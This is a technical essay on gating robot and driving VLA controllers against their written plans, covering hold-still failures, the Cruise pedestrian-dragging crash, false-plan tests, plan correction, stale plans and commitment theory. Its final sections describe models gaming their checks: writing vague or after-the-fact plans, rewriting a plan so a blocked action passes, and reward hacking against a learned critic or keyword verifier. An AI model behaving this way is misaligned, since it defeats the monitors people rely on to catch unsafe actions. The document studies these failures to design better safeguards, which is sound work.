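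An arm that can hold still has much more time. If one action fails the consistency check, the arm can try others. If they all fail, it should take a new image and replan, and if the new plan doesn't help, it should ask a person. Replanning is less likely to help a controller such as ORION, which barely responds to the meaning of its plan.

If the arm seems to have misread the whole table, it should skip these steps and call a person immediately. The drawbacks of calling a person too often are a separate question.

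### Making the robot hold still

A gate that deletes a robot's instruction may not stop the robot from moving. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested this on six trained VLAs in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible. With an empty instruction, all six moved in every one of 200 episodes, and five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94% of episodes.

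This is probably because every example in the models' training data pairs an instruction with a movement, and none has waiting as the right response.

Jang and colleagues compared four remedies. The first is an interlock that blocks all movement unless there is an instruction. They calculated its effect from their existing recordings and ran the other three in the simulator.

| Remedy | With no real task to do | With a real instruction |
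|---|---|---|
| Block movement if the instruction is empty | Stops the robot if the instruction is empty, but not if it is "do something" or "xxx" | No effect |
| Add "if no task is given do not move" | Never kept any of the six models still | One model's success fell from 75.5% to 1% |
| Hold if the first action is nearly the same as with an empty instruction | Kept five models still in 96% to 100% of episodes | Wrongly held those five in 0% to 5% of episodes |
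| Train the model to hold still | Prevented all task completions, but the arm often drifted by 5 cm or more | Little change in success |

The interlock would have let π0.5 complete a task in 180 of 200 episodes when the instruction was "do something" and in 173 when it was "xxx". The third remedy also worked badly for π0.5, holding it still for 22% of real instructions and letting it move in 34% of the "xxx" episodes.

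The models had even more trouble with impossible instructions. When told to do things like "eat the cream cheese", two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T model moved in all 400 episodes and completed some other task in 61% and 73% of them. The models trained to hold still also moved every time the instruction named an object that wasn't there.

These tests were all in simulation, in a single kitchen layout, with models that don't write a plan first. They still matter for a robot with a separate planner, because if the plan gate rejects a command and sends an empty message instead, the arm may start a task it wasn't given. The gate should therefore send a hold-position command directly to the motors, which kept the arm in place every time in the simulations.

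Jang and colleagues argue that the model itself should state what it is about to do and whether to start. A reasoning VLA could do this with a plan such as "wait for an instruction". A gate could then block any movement as inconsistent with the plan, but they did not test such a system.

### When the fallback misreads the scene

A fallback that moves the robot can cause harm if it relies on incorrect information about the scene. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Times in the table are measured from the taxi's impact.

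| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.3 s | The taxi's software correctly identifies the pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its software wrongly classifies the crash as a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to its video and sound |
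| 5.8 s | Wheel slip caused by her legs makes the taxi begin to stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest after dragging her about 6 m |

Pulling over was the taxi's fallback. The industry calls the goal of such a fallback a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Moving out of traffic is sensible after many faults, but it was terrible here because the pedestrian was under the car.

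A consistency check would not have helped, because if the stated plan had been "pull over out of traffic", the taxi's movement would have matched it. A safety check that used the same list of objects would also have missed her, because the software had lost track of her. The taxi had braked hard because its software treated the object in front as a possible person, but the decision to pull over relied instead on the software's mistaken classification of the collision as a side impact.

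A much simpler signal ended the dragging. The wheel was spinning without moving the car as expected, so the taxi went into a degraded mode and stopped. Otherwise the dragging might have continued for up to 30 m. A monitor that compares actual and predicted movement can detect a problem even when the vision software cannot identify it.

Koopman argues that a vehicle shouldn't move after a crash until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. Remote staff connected within about three seconds of the taxi's first stop. They could see and hear the collision, but by then the taxi was already pulling over.

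Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2025), which quotes Cruise as saying the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary.

Staying put can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing. A designer should list what the robot must know before it uses any fallback that involves moving. For pulling over after a crash, the list would include the position of everyone nearby and confirmation that nothing is under the vehicle. If any item is unknown, the vehicle should normally stay still and call a person, moving only to escape a danger it can confirm, such as an approaching train.

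## When the plan is wrong or out of date

A controller bound to its plan will carry out the plan's mistakes, and a strict gate will block any braking that might have compensated for them. This is the most serious objection to binding, because the harm grows as enforcement becomes more effective.

### A test with a false plan

Nguyen and colleagues replaced Alpamayo 1.5's own reasoning with the false text "road is clear, accelerate". They tested this with three obstacles and ran each case four times.

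| Obstacle | With the model's own text | With the false text |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | Stopped every time | Hit the pedestrian in 4 of 4 runs |
| Pedestrian in the centre | Stopped every time | Hit the pedestrian in 3 of 4 runs |
| Stopped car filling the lane | Stopped every time | Stopped every time |

Four runs are too few to show that the pedestrian in the centre was safer than the one near the kerb. The difference between seven crashes in eight runs with a pedestrian and none in four with a car is less likely to be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override the images when an obstacle is visually marginal, but not when it dominates the view. This is dangerous in a road vehicle because people take up less of the view than cars do and are more likely to be killed if hit.

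The test was harsher than ordinary driving in one way, because it repeated the false text at every step, while a model that makes its own mistake can correct it when the next images arrive. But Alpamayo 1.5 also wrote false text on its own. When it mentioned a traffic light that was red and less than 10 m away, it failed to give the right colour about 13% of the time.

The simulator's unfamiliar images probably made all these figures worse than they would be on a real street. Nguyen and colleagues expect false text to influence the car less when the images are familiar, but still to push it in the same direction.

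These crashes result from faithfulness, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as trading off against robustness. ORION avoids such crashes because the meaning of its text has little effect on its actions. A strict gate would remove that protection without making ORION's text any more faithful.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two ways to ease the trade-off. A developer could detect false statements before they reach the part of the model that generates the path, or could limit the text's influence on decisions that affect safety.

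### Correcting the plan first

TRUST, the system that Karnik and colleagues built, takes the first approach. It corrects a plan while the model is still writing it:

1. The researchers generate six plans for each of many scenes and keep the scenes in which the plans contradict one another.
2. A judge, Claude Opus 5, compares each plan with the camera images. It marks a plan correct only if the images support what the plan states about the scene and the proposed behaviour is appropriate. The researchers discard unclear cases.
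3. They train a second, smaller model on about 49,000 of these labelled plans. From the images and the first few words of a plan, it predicts the probability that the finished plan will be correct.
4. While the car drives, the second model updates its prediction after every token.
5. If the probability falls below a threshold, TRUST scores the ten likeliest next tokens and shifts the odds towards those that are more likely to lead to a correct plan.
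6. The finished plan goes to the controller as usual.

For the fifth step, let $\pi(w)$ be the driving model's probability for the next token $w$. Let $g(w)$ be the second model's score for the plan if it continues with $w$, expressed as log-odds, and let $\bar g$ be the average score of the ten candidates. The new probabilities are proportional to

$$\pi(w)\, e^{\beta\,(g(w) - \bar g)}$$

Karnik and colleagues set $\beta$, the strength of the correction, to 15 for driving. As an invented example, suppose the model gives "nudge" a probability of 0.6 and "stop" 0.3, and "stop" scores 0.1 higher. The correction multiplies the odds of "stop" against "nudge" by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, so "stop" becomes more than twice as likely as "nudge".

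In one real scene with a stop sign ahead, the uncorrected plan was to nudge left around a stopped vehicle that didn't exist. With TRUST, the model's written plan was to stop for the sign.

The table compares TRUST with a simpler method, which generates four complete plans and uses the one the second model scores highest. That method can't help when all four plans are wrong.

| Measure | Original model | Best of four plans | TRUST |
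|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plans, out of 730 | 75.9% | 85.9% | 90.0% |
| Collisions, 300 hard clips | 15.3% | 15.3% | 10.7% |
| Close encounters, 300 hard clips | 5.0% | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| Collisions, all 888 clips | 16.2% | 16.3% | 15.3% |

The same judge labelled the training data and marked the results, so the second model may have learned some of the judge's quirks. When a different judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, marked plans from 100 of the scenes, the share marked correct rose from 67.8% to 79.5%. The improvement seems real, but the share of plans that are still wrong could be closer to a fifth than a tenth.

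The fall in collisions was statistically significant on the hard clips but not across all 888 clips. Converting the percentages into counts shows why. Collisions fell from 46 to 32 on the hard clips but only from 144 to 136 overall, so they must have risen from 98 to 104 on the other 588. That rise could easily be chance, but there is no sign that TRUST made the car safer on those clips.

Karnik and colleagues defined a hard clip as one where the original model's car strayed more than 30 m from the recorded route. Choosing clips on which the original model did badly could make any second attempt look better. But the best-of-four method had the same advantage and its collision rate on those clips didn't change, so the selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

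Correcting the plan had no measurable effect on the robot arm's success rate. The share of DeepThinkVLA's plans that correctly stated whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the arm completed 78.3% of 1,509 tasks with TRUST and 78.9% without it. TRUST turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. This fits the earlier evidence that DeepThinkVLA responds only weakly to the meaning of its text.

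A correct plan can still help a robot arm succeed despite a wrong instruction when text is the arm's only source for the goal. Trinh and colleagues found that the plan recovered 47.8 percentage points of lost success in this case.

Correcting a plan helps only if the plan affects how the robot moves, but if the controller must follow the plan closely, every error that the correction misses reaches the motors. If a car writes a plan every 2.5 seconds, as in Seo and Joa's simulations, a 10% error rate means one wrong plan every 25 seconds on average. Ordinary driving may produce fewer errors, because the researchers built their dataset from scenes where the model contradicted itself. TRUST also slows the model down and makes a few correct plans wrong.

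### Plans that were right when the model wrote them

TRUST's judge compares each driving plan with camera images from a single instant, so a plan can pass and be wrong two seconds later.

*Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners*, a 2026 paper on robot navigation, writes $t'$ for the moment when a slow reasoning model starts work on an image and $t$ for the moment when a fast planner acts on the result. The planner's information is then $t - t'$ old. If a model takes half a second to write a plan and the robot follows it for three seconds, this lag grows from 0.5 to 3.5 seconds. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers more than 5 m in 3.5 seconds.

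Some designs lengthen the lag on purpose to save computation. In *Libra-VLA* (2026), a large model produces rough intentions for several action chunks at once and puts them in a queue. A smaller model takes them out one at a time and fills in the exact movements. The large model runs again only when the queue is empty. If the queue holds four intentions, the fourth is based on images the robot took before it started the first chunk.

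The fast part of the system often has no way to allow for this. *Leap-VLA* (2026) points out that π0.5 and its predecessor ignore the age of the information they act on. It also describes Fast-in-Slow, whose fast part uses the slow part's latest output however old it is. Such a controller will follow an old plan as readily as a new one, so the gate has to track the plan's age.

### Theories of when to keep a plan

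Philosophers and AI researchers were working on this question decades before robots wrote plans in English. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) start from the fact that thinking takes time, during which the world may change. An agent can't weigh every option at every moment, and plans reduce how much it has to think. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can work out how to get there, ignore options that would make her miss it, and arrange the rest of her day on the assumption that she will go.

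Plans can do this only if they are fairly stable, but an agent must also be able to give them up, because nobody foresees everything. Bratman and colleagues address this with two components. A compatibility filter discards options that conflict with the agent's current plans. A filter override lets a conflicting option through if it meets certain conditions, such as offering a much cheaper way to do the job. The agent then reconsiders its plan and may still decide to keep it.

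Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) call an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan and bold when it doesn't. Their example is Rosie, a repair robot that arrives with a replacement tube to fix a dead computer screen.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was it worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders at length and repairs it | No, the small gain cost too much time |
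| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, the plan didn't change |
| A spare tube of another type, worse than Rosie's | Carries on | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, and comparing them would be quick | Carries on | No, a quick comparison would have paid off |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing them would disrupt other work | Carries on | Yes |

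No override can trigger reconsideration in exactly the cases where a worthwhile change would follow. If one could, Rosie would have nothing left to think about and could simply switch plans whenever the override fired. A designer who reduces pointless reconsideration will also make Rosie miss more good opportunities.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe commitment in terms of what the agent keeps to and what makes it stop. They distinguish three kinds of agent by the stopping condition. Suppose an arm has committed to picking up the soup:

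- A blindly committed arm ignores any new information that conflicts with the commitment, so it keeps reaching even after someone has taken the can away.
- A single-minded arm gives up when its beliefs change, for instance when it registers that the can has gone.
- An open-minded arm also gives up when its goals change, for instance when the user asks for butter instead.

*Modeling Rational Agents* similarly describes Cohen and Levesque's "fanatical" agent, which keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that it never can.

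Open-minded commitment depends on the robot having one consistent set of beliefs. In the false-plan test, the inserted text described a clear road while the images showed a pedestrian. If the gate takes the robot's beliefs from its text, it will keep the commitment to accelerate. Software that doesn't read the plan therefore needs to check sensor data to decide whether to drop it.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested bold and cautious agents in a version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by filling holes that appear at random. According to Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, cautious agents reconsidered their plans at every clock tick, bold agents only after finishing their current task, and others after a fixed number of ticks. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because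 they wasted no time reconsidering, while cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose writing a new plan stops the robot for $c$ seconds, and something relevant changes $\lambda$ times a second on average. Suppose also that a second spent following an outdated plan is as bad as $w$ seconds of lost work. If the robot replans every $T$ seconds, and changes are rare enough that two seldom fall in the same interval, its average loss per second is about

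$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{w\lambda T}{2}$$

because a change comes, on average, halfway through the interval. The loss is smallest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{w\lambda}}$$

With $c = 0.5$ and $w = 1$, the robot should replan about every 7 seconds if something changes once every 50 seconds, and about every 2 seconds if something changes every 5 seconds. If an outdated plan could hurt someone, $w$ is much larger. At $w = 25$, the robot should replan every 1.4 seconds even if something changes only once every 50 seconds.

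Cariani objects that a clock is a crude trigger, because whether an agent should reconsider depends on what has changed, not on how much time has passed. In an invented example, an agent heading for a hole worth 10 points can ignore a new one worth 11 but should consider one worth 80. Comparing the overall value of both options would inform the choice better, but it would take almost as much computation as making the decision again. Cariani proposes that an agent reconsider whenever a conflicting option scores high enough on a single measure that takes almost no computation to check.

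A robot can detect many changes with little computation. If its vision system is already tracking a can and a hand, it can check whether the can has moved more than 5 cm or the hand has come within 30 cm. Those were two of the conditions for abandoning the soup plan in the earlier example of a complete commitment. A clock is still useful as a backstop for changes that these checks miss.

In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) treat a plan as advice, one resource among several that an agent uses as it keeps deciding what to do. They reject plan execution, in which a simple mechanism carries out the plan step by step, like a computer program, and returns control to the planner if something goes wrong. They argue that this requires impossibly detailed plans and leaves out the work of relating the plan's words to the things in front of the agent.

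Their evidence comes from people following instructions. Three people who didn't know a part of Boston found a subway station there from a single sentence of directions, although the sentence left out a detour round a fence and one of the streets had no sign. Someone who tells a walker to go to the end of the street also assumes that the walker will have the sense to disobey if the street is full of slush or dangerous-looking people. In recordings of two people playing a video game together, a player told to "turn left" might first turn right to kill a monster, and both players would still consider the instruction followed.

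A gate that compares every chunk with the text would block that right turn, while one that checks the outcome at the end of the step would allow it. This is a good reason to write commitments about results and fixed limits, and to leave the route open where nobody depends on it.

But Agre and Chapman also explain that their players needed so few words because both were skilled, saw the same screen and understood the game in the same way. A robot's controller may not share the overseer's understanding of the task. When DeepThinkVLA writes that it will release an object but closes its gripper, that is probably not a sensible reading of the instruction.

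The theories also assume a different reason for keeping to a plan, which for Bratman and colleagues is mainly that it saves the agent from thinking. But other people, such as the care worker who approved the plan or the person reaching across the table, also rely on a robot's stated plan. Rosie can swap one tube for another without telling anyone. A robot that someone is watching should be slower to take up an unexpected opportunity, even when reconsidering takes no effort, because changing course makes the displayed plan false. This reasoning doesn't extend to danger, because nobody is relying on the robot to continue a movement that would hit them.

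### Rules for departing from a plan

These arguments lead to four rules for a gate.

A controller may use the robot's stated plan as a reason to block an action, but must never use it as a reason to allow one. If the plan is "The road is clear, accelerate," the controller can block a left turn because it conflicts with the plan, but it can't treat the plan as evidence that the road is clear. The safety check has to determine that from its own sensors, using limits that the plan can't change.

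**A robot doesn't need to state a protective reaction before making it.** An arm may pull back from a child's hand, and a car may brake for a pedestrian, whatever the plan is. The designer should list these reactions in advance, because a model that could label any movement protective could exempt any movement from its stated plan. Braking and holding still usually belong on the list. Swerving is more doubtful because it can take a car into someone else's path, and the Cruise taxi's attempt to pull over shows that a movement meant to reduce risk can cause terrible harm.

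**Any other departure from the plan needs a new plan first.** If a bottle slips from a robot's right hand and lands near its left, the robot should write "pick up the bottle with the left hand" before reaching for it. If a person approved the old plan, the new one may need approval too.

A plan should expire after a time limit that starts when the cameras take the images, not when the model finishes writing the plan. The designer can base this limit on how quickly the scene could change. Suppose a person stands 3 m from the arm's path, could walk towards it at 1.5 m/s, and must never be closer to it than 0.3 m. The plan is then valid for $(3 - 0.3)/1.5 = 1.8$ seconds. If the model took half a second to write it, the arm has 1.3 seconds left to use it.

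Expiry must not free the controller. If plans only forbid things, a robot whose plan has run out would have no restrictions except the safety limits. The gate should therefore require a current plan for all ordinary movement. Let $S$ be the set of safe actions, $C$ the actions consistent with the plan and $P$ the protective reactions. The gate allows

$$S \cap (C \cup P) \;\text{ while the plan is current, and }\; S \cap P \;\text{ after it expires.}$$

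Here is how the rules apply to some of the cases so far:

| Situation | Proposed action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is to pick up the soup, and a child reaches in | Pull the arm back | Allowed as a protective reaction |
| The plan is to accelerate, and a pedestrian is near the kerb | Accelerate | Blocked, if the safety check detects the pedestrian |
| The plan is to pick up one can of soup, and another is closer | Take the closer can | Needs a new plan |
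| The plan is to put the soup in the basket, with no set route | Go round a mug | Allowed, within the safety limits |
| The plan has expired | Continue reaching | Blocked until there is a new plan |

The exemption for protective reactions would not have saved the pedestrian in the false-plan test. It lets braking through the gate, but the false text had already stopped the controller from proposing to brake. Only a safety check that detected the pedestrian independently could have intervened.

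A designer could also apply the first rule inside the controller. Seo and Joa's dial for Alpamayo 1.5 calculates corrections to the car's path with and without the text. The same software could produce two complete paths, and the car could follow whichever was slower at each moment, so the text could only make the car more careful. If the path with the text accelerated at 1 m/s² and the path without it braked at 3 m/s², the car would brake.

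This is only a suggestion, and it has drawbacks. It works only if the car brakes for the pedestrian when it has no text at all, but Nguyen and colleagues compared the false text only with the model's own text. The car would also slow down for anything either path treated as a hazard. On the suburban route where the model kept writing about speed bumps that weren't there, the car would probably have stayed stuck.

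### How pilots leave a clearance

Aviation has long had rules for departing from an agreed plan. A clearance is air traffic control's permission for an aircraft to proceed in a particular way. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, a pilot may deviate from a clearance with an amended clearance, in an emergency, or in response to a resolution advisory, which is an instruction from the aircraft's own collision-avoidance system, such as to climb or descend. A pilot who deviates because of an emergency or an advisory must notify air traffic control as soon as possible. A pilot who is unsure what a clearance means must ask immediately.

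The aviation rules closely match the rules for robots. An amended clearance corresponds to a new plan, and a resolution advisory to a protective reaction. The duty to notify suggests that a robot should also report a protective departure immediately after making it. A message such as "I pulled back because a hand came within 30 cm" would correct the plan on the overseer's screen and leave a record for an investigator. The gate should write that message from the trigger that fired, since the model's explanation might differ.

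The FAA's *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995), a rule from the US aviation regulator, wrote into law a policy that had begun while pilots were first testing the collision-avoidance system. The policy lets pilots deviate from a clearance to follow the system's advisory even when there is no emergency, so they don't have to decide how serious the danger is before responding.

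The rules are different when a pilot merely prefers another plan. The FAA expects a pilot who would rather use another runway, or make a full turn to leave more space, to tell air traffic control and cooperate so that the change doesn't disrupt other traffic. A robot that finds a better can of soup is in much the same position.

The comparison with air traffic control is weaker in one important respect. Air traffic control issues a clearance using its own picture of the traffic, so the clearance can correct a pilot's mistake about where other aircraft are. A robot's model writes its plan from the same images that the robot's controller receives, so the plan may just repeat the controller's mistake.

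The emergency exception also relies on the pilot's judgement. If a robot's model is wrong enough about the scene to produce a false plan, it may be no better at detecting an emergency. The exception for advisories is safer to copy because a separate device with a narrow function determines when it applies.

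## How a system can pass the check without being bound

A gate can follow all of these rules and still not constrain the controller. If a robot's log shows a thousand passed checks in a row, the controller may be following its plans closely. But the plans may also be too vague to rule anything out, the model may be writing them to fit actions it has already chosen, or the verifier may be making the same mistakes as the controller. A robot can also cause harm through a series of steps that each match the plan.

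These failures usually come from ordinary faults in measurement and training. They don't require a model that is trying to get round the gate.

### Plans that rule out almost nothing

A car that writes "proceed carefully" can do nearly anything and still match its plan. A designer can measure this by counting. Let $A$ be the set of actions that are feasible at a given moment, and $A_z$ the ones that plan $z$ allows. The plan's specificity, in bits, is

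$$b(z) = -\log_2 \frac{|A_z|}{|A|}$$

Each extra bit halves the number of actions the plan allows. The shares below are invented, and the last column gives the chance that a controller choosing at random would pass ten checks in a row.

| Plan | Feasible actions allowed | Specificity | Ten random passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proceed carefully" | 95% | 0.07 bits | 60% |
| "Slow down" | 40% | 1.3 bits | 0.01% |
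| "Stop before the line" | 5% | 4.3 bits | Practically zero |

Counting the paths that a plan allows requires a list of possible paths. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) groups 489,042 recorded paths into 8,192 typical ones for a different purpose. A designer could drop from such a list the paths that the car can't follow from its current position and speed, then run the verifier on the rest. If the verifier accepts 200 of 4,000 paths, the plan narrows the choice of path by log₂(4,000/200), or about 4.3 bits.

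Running the verifier also reveals leniency that a person reading the plan would miss. Foutter and colleagues told their automated judge to accept a justification as consistent with the path if it was vague and made no specific claim about movement. This keeps the judge from reporting contradictions that aren't there, but it also makes vague justifications the easiest to get accepted.

The score depends heavily on which actions count as feasible. Suppose the plan "proceed carefully" allows 3,800 of 4,000 feasible paths. If the designer forgets to remove another 4,000 paths that leave the road from the feasible set, and the verifier rejects them all, the score rises from 0.07 to 1.07 bits even though the plan hasn't changed.

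The gate could require a new plan when the stated one falls below a minimum number of bits. This would work better with a separate minimum for whatever matters at that step, such as speed near a crossing or the choice of object on a table. With ten objects in reach, "pick up the soup" gives 3.3 bits of information about the choice of object, while "pick up the next item" gives none. If there were only a single minimum for the whole plan, such as 2 bits, a model could reach it by adding harmless detail. For example, "Proceed carefully, keeping within 5 cm of the lane centre" rules out most paths but still lets the car drive through a crossing at any speed.

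### Plans written to fit an action

Even a specific plan can fail to bind the controller if the robot acts before the plan is written. In Lu and colleagues' TacitVLA design, the model writes its text while the robot is already moving on tasks that need memory. This saves time, but text written during a movement can't have guided its start, so a gate that compared the two would be checking the movement against a commentary on it.

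The problem can also come from the training data. Developers often have a large model write the explanations that a driving model will learn from, and they show the large model the path the human driver took. Huang and colleagues had people rate explanations written with and without access to that path. Severe hallucinations appeared in 50% of the explanations written with access and 29% of those written without it. In one example, the model justified a turn by inventing a sign that required the turn.

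Foutter and colleagues used this arrangement to train their own driving model. They gave Gemini the camera image with the driven path marked in red, a top-down view of the path and a chart of the car's speed. They then told it to justify the manoeuvre without mentioning any of these. The resulting text reads as if the scene alone had led to the decision.

Making the model commit to a decision before it sees its options is a partial remedy. Huang and colleagues had a model write its decision from the camera images, the car's recent motion and the navigation instruction. The model then saw a set of candidate paths and chose the one closest to its decision. It picked the recorded path in 76.4% of test scenes, while a model trained with the same reward that saw the candidates from the start picked it in 61.1%. At run time, a gate can do something similar by storing the plan before the controller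 begins to generate an action and ignoring later edits.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* changes the training data instead. A rule-based planner produces the example paths, and software turns the planner's record of constraints, rejected options and scores into the accompanying text, so the text describes what determined each example path.

Neither remedy guarantees that the finished controller uses its plan, so the developer still needs an intervention test.

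A system can also pass the check by rewriting its plan to fit an action that was blocked. Suppose the gate blocks a reach for the cream cheese, and the model then writes "pick up the cream cheese" and repeats the reach, which now passes. The gate should compare each new plan with the user's request and flag any plan that permits the action it has just rejected. It shouldn't reject such plans automatically, because sometimes the old plan was wrong.

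### What a consistency check can prove

In the paper that introduced Pinocchio, a model trained to detect inconsistent reasoning, Foutter and colleagues define a faithful plan as one through which the action is actually produced. Their driving model writes a scene description $z_1$, then a justification $z_2$, then a decision $z_3$ from a fixed list, such as "yield" with "lane keeping". The path $a$ comes last. The plan is faithful if, whenever someone overwrites stage $k$ with different text $z'$, everything afterwards follows from the new text:

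$$P\big(a \;\big|\; o,\, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1},\, \text{set } z_k \text{ to } z'\big) = \sum_{z_{k+1}, \dots, z_K} P(z_{k+1}, \dots, z_K \mid z')\; P(a \mid z_K)$$

Here "set" means someone replaces the text by hand. The right-hand side averages over whatever the model writes next, and the path depends only on the final stage $z_K$. If someone changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, even if it would have stayed in its lane based on the images alone.

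Testing every stage this way during training would be impractical, so they use consistency as a substitute. They check five pairs: image and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and justification and path. Each check $R(u,v)$ gives 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and the total is their product:

$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

The proof starts from the fact that each stage in a faithful model comes only from the one before it, so the content of every stage must be traceable to the earlier ones. A perfect judge would therefore find a match in all five pairs, and $\mathcal{F}$ would always equal 1. Consistency is thus necessary for faithfulness, but it isn't sufficient, because a model could work out the path directly from the images and separately write text that fits.

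Even the first half of the proof holds only if words have their usual effects. A car that reliably turned right after writing "turn left" would satisfy the causal definition, since its text would determine its path, but it would fail the consistency check.

### Driving that improved without better reasoning

The same paper gives evidence that the text and the driving can diverge during training. Foutter and colleagues compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

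The later version's sideways accuracy improved most reliably in scenes where its text was also better. But it also improved in scenes where neither version's text fitted, and in scenes where the annotator preferred the earlier version's text. So training had improved the path in ways that didn't depend on better reasoning. The pattern is only rough, because the 200 scenes were split into six groups, and the paper calls the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive.

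They then trained Pinocchio, a much smaller model than Gemini, to judge the five pairs. Gemini labelled all 40,000 training examples, which came in equal parts from Gemini's annotations, a driving model's output, records with one part swapped in from another scene, and records in which Gemini had inserted a contradiction. On 100 examples that four people also judged, Gemini's labels agreed with the majority 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Pinocchio reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on examples it hadn't seen.

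Pinocchio's verdicts became part of the reward for training the driving model:

$$r = -\,\text{path error} + \sum_{(u,v)} \log P(\text{consistent}) + r_{\text{format}}$$

The last term rewards output in the right format. Because of the logarithm, a single pair with a low probability lowers the sum sharply. If Pinocchio gives all five pairs a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.5. If one of them falls to 0.01, the sum is −5.0, and the drop reduces the reward as much as an extra 4.5 m of path error.

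The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. The off-the-shelf judge is a general model that compared the driving model's output with a reference explanation and path.

| Reward | Path error | All pairs consistent | Description fits image | Justification fits path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (demonstrations only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
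| Path error | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Off-the-shelf judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Path error and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

The headline gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between the last row and the two rows above it. On American scenes, the lead over the off-the-shelf judge shrank to 2.4 points. Even after this training, nearly four in ten outputs contained at least one mismatch.

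Foutter and colleagues also report that their model responded to rare hazards 1.6 times as well as Alpamayo 1.5. That figure comes from 66 edited scenes. The reported percentages correspond to about five scenes in which both text and path responded properly, compared with three for Alpamayo, so the difference could easily be chance.

### When the critic becomes the target

A model trained to satisfy a critic may learn whatever the critic accepts, even when the critic is wrong. Pinocchio was least accurate on the two pairs that involve describing and interpreting the scene, and the model trained with it did worse than the off-the-shelf judge on those pairs. Foutter and colleagues conclude that the critic's limitations carry over into the reward. The off-the-shelf judge also had a reference description of each scene for comparison, which may explain part of the gap.

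The evaluation also can't rule out that scores rose without the explanations improving. Gemini wrote the explanations in the training data, labelled the examples used to train Pinocchio, and scored the final results. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of weak justification, the driving model could learn to produce it and the final score would rise. None of the five checks measures specificity, so vaguer text could also raise the score. The gains may still be real, and Gemini's agreement with people is some evidence for its scores, but those people judged text produced before the driving model had trained against the critic.

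In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut, using only a vision-language model's success or failure labels. The model often labelled the task complete too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut. The arm's reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

To fix this, they improved the verifier before training began. They cut a few successful demonstrations off at every possible point, so that most clips showed an unfinished task. A second model then rewrote the verifier's instruction to reduce false reports of success. They weighted false reports so heavily that some searches got stuck on an instruction that made the verifier never report success, which is equivalent to a gate whose check blocks everything.

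Adding checks can also increase reward hacking. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to decide whether to answer questions about images. When the reward checked the answer for keywords, 30.6% of a small model's responses to ambiguous questions exploited the reward instead of doing the task. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised that to 36.7%, because a model can mention an object without using it as evidence. On a separate set of questions about charts, a judge that assessed meaning reduced reward hacking.

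The main defence is held-out tests, which the developers never use in training. For a robot, these could include intervention tests, human ratings and checks on physical outcomes. If the critic's score rises and the held-out results don't, the model is probably learning to satisfy the critic. Yao and colleagues also suggest looking only at outputs whose reward went up during training. If failures are more common among those than among all outputs, training is creating failures, not just leaving old ones in place.

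A held-out test becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer who trains twenty versions and releases the one with the best result has in effect trained on the test. Someone should keep a fresh set of scenes for the final decision.

### Verifiers with the same blind spots

Suppose a controller misreads 50 scenes in 1,000, and the verifier overlooks 10% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, five bad actions get through. If the two share an image encoder and the verifier overlooks 80% of the scenes that the controller misreads, 40 get through. The verifier's average accuracy wouldn't reveal this difference.

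Giving the verifier different evidence helps more than using another company's model. Yu and colleagues tested monitors on 100 Alpamayo 1.5 plans that people had judged sound, 26 of which didn't match the car's path.

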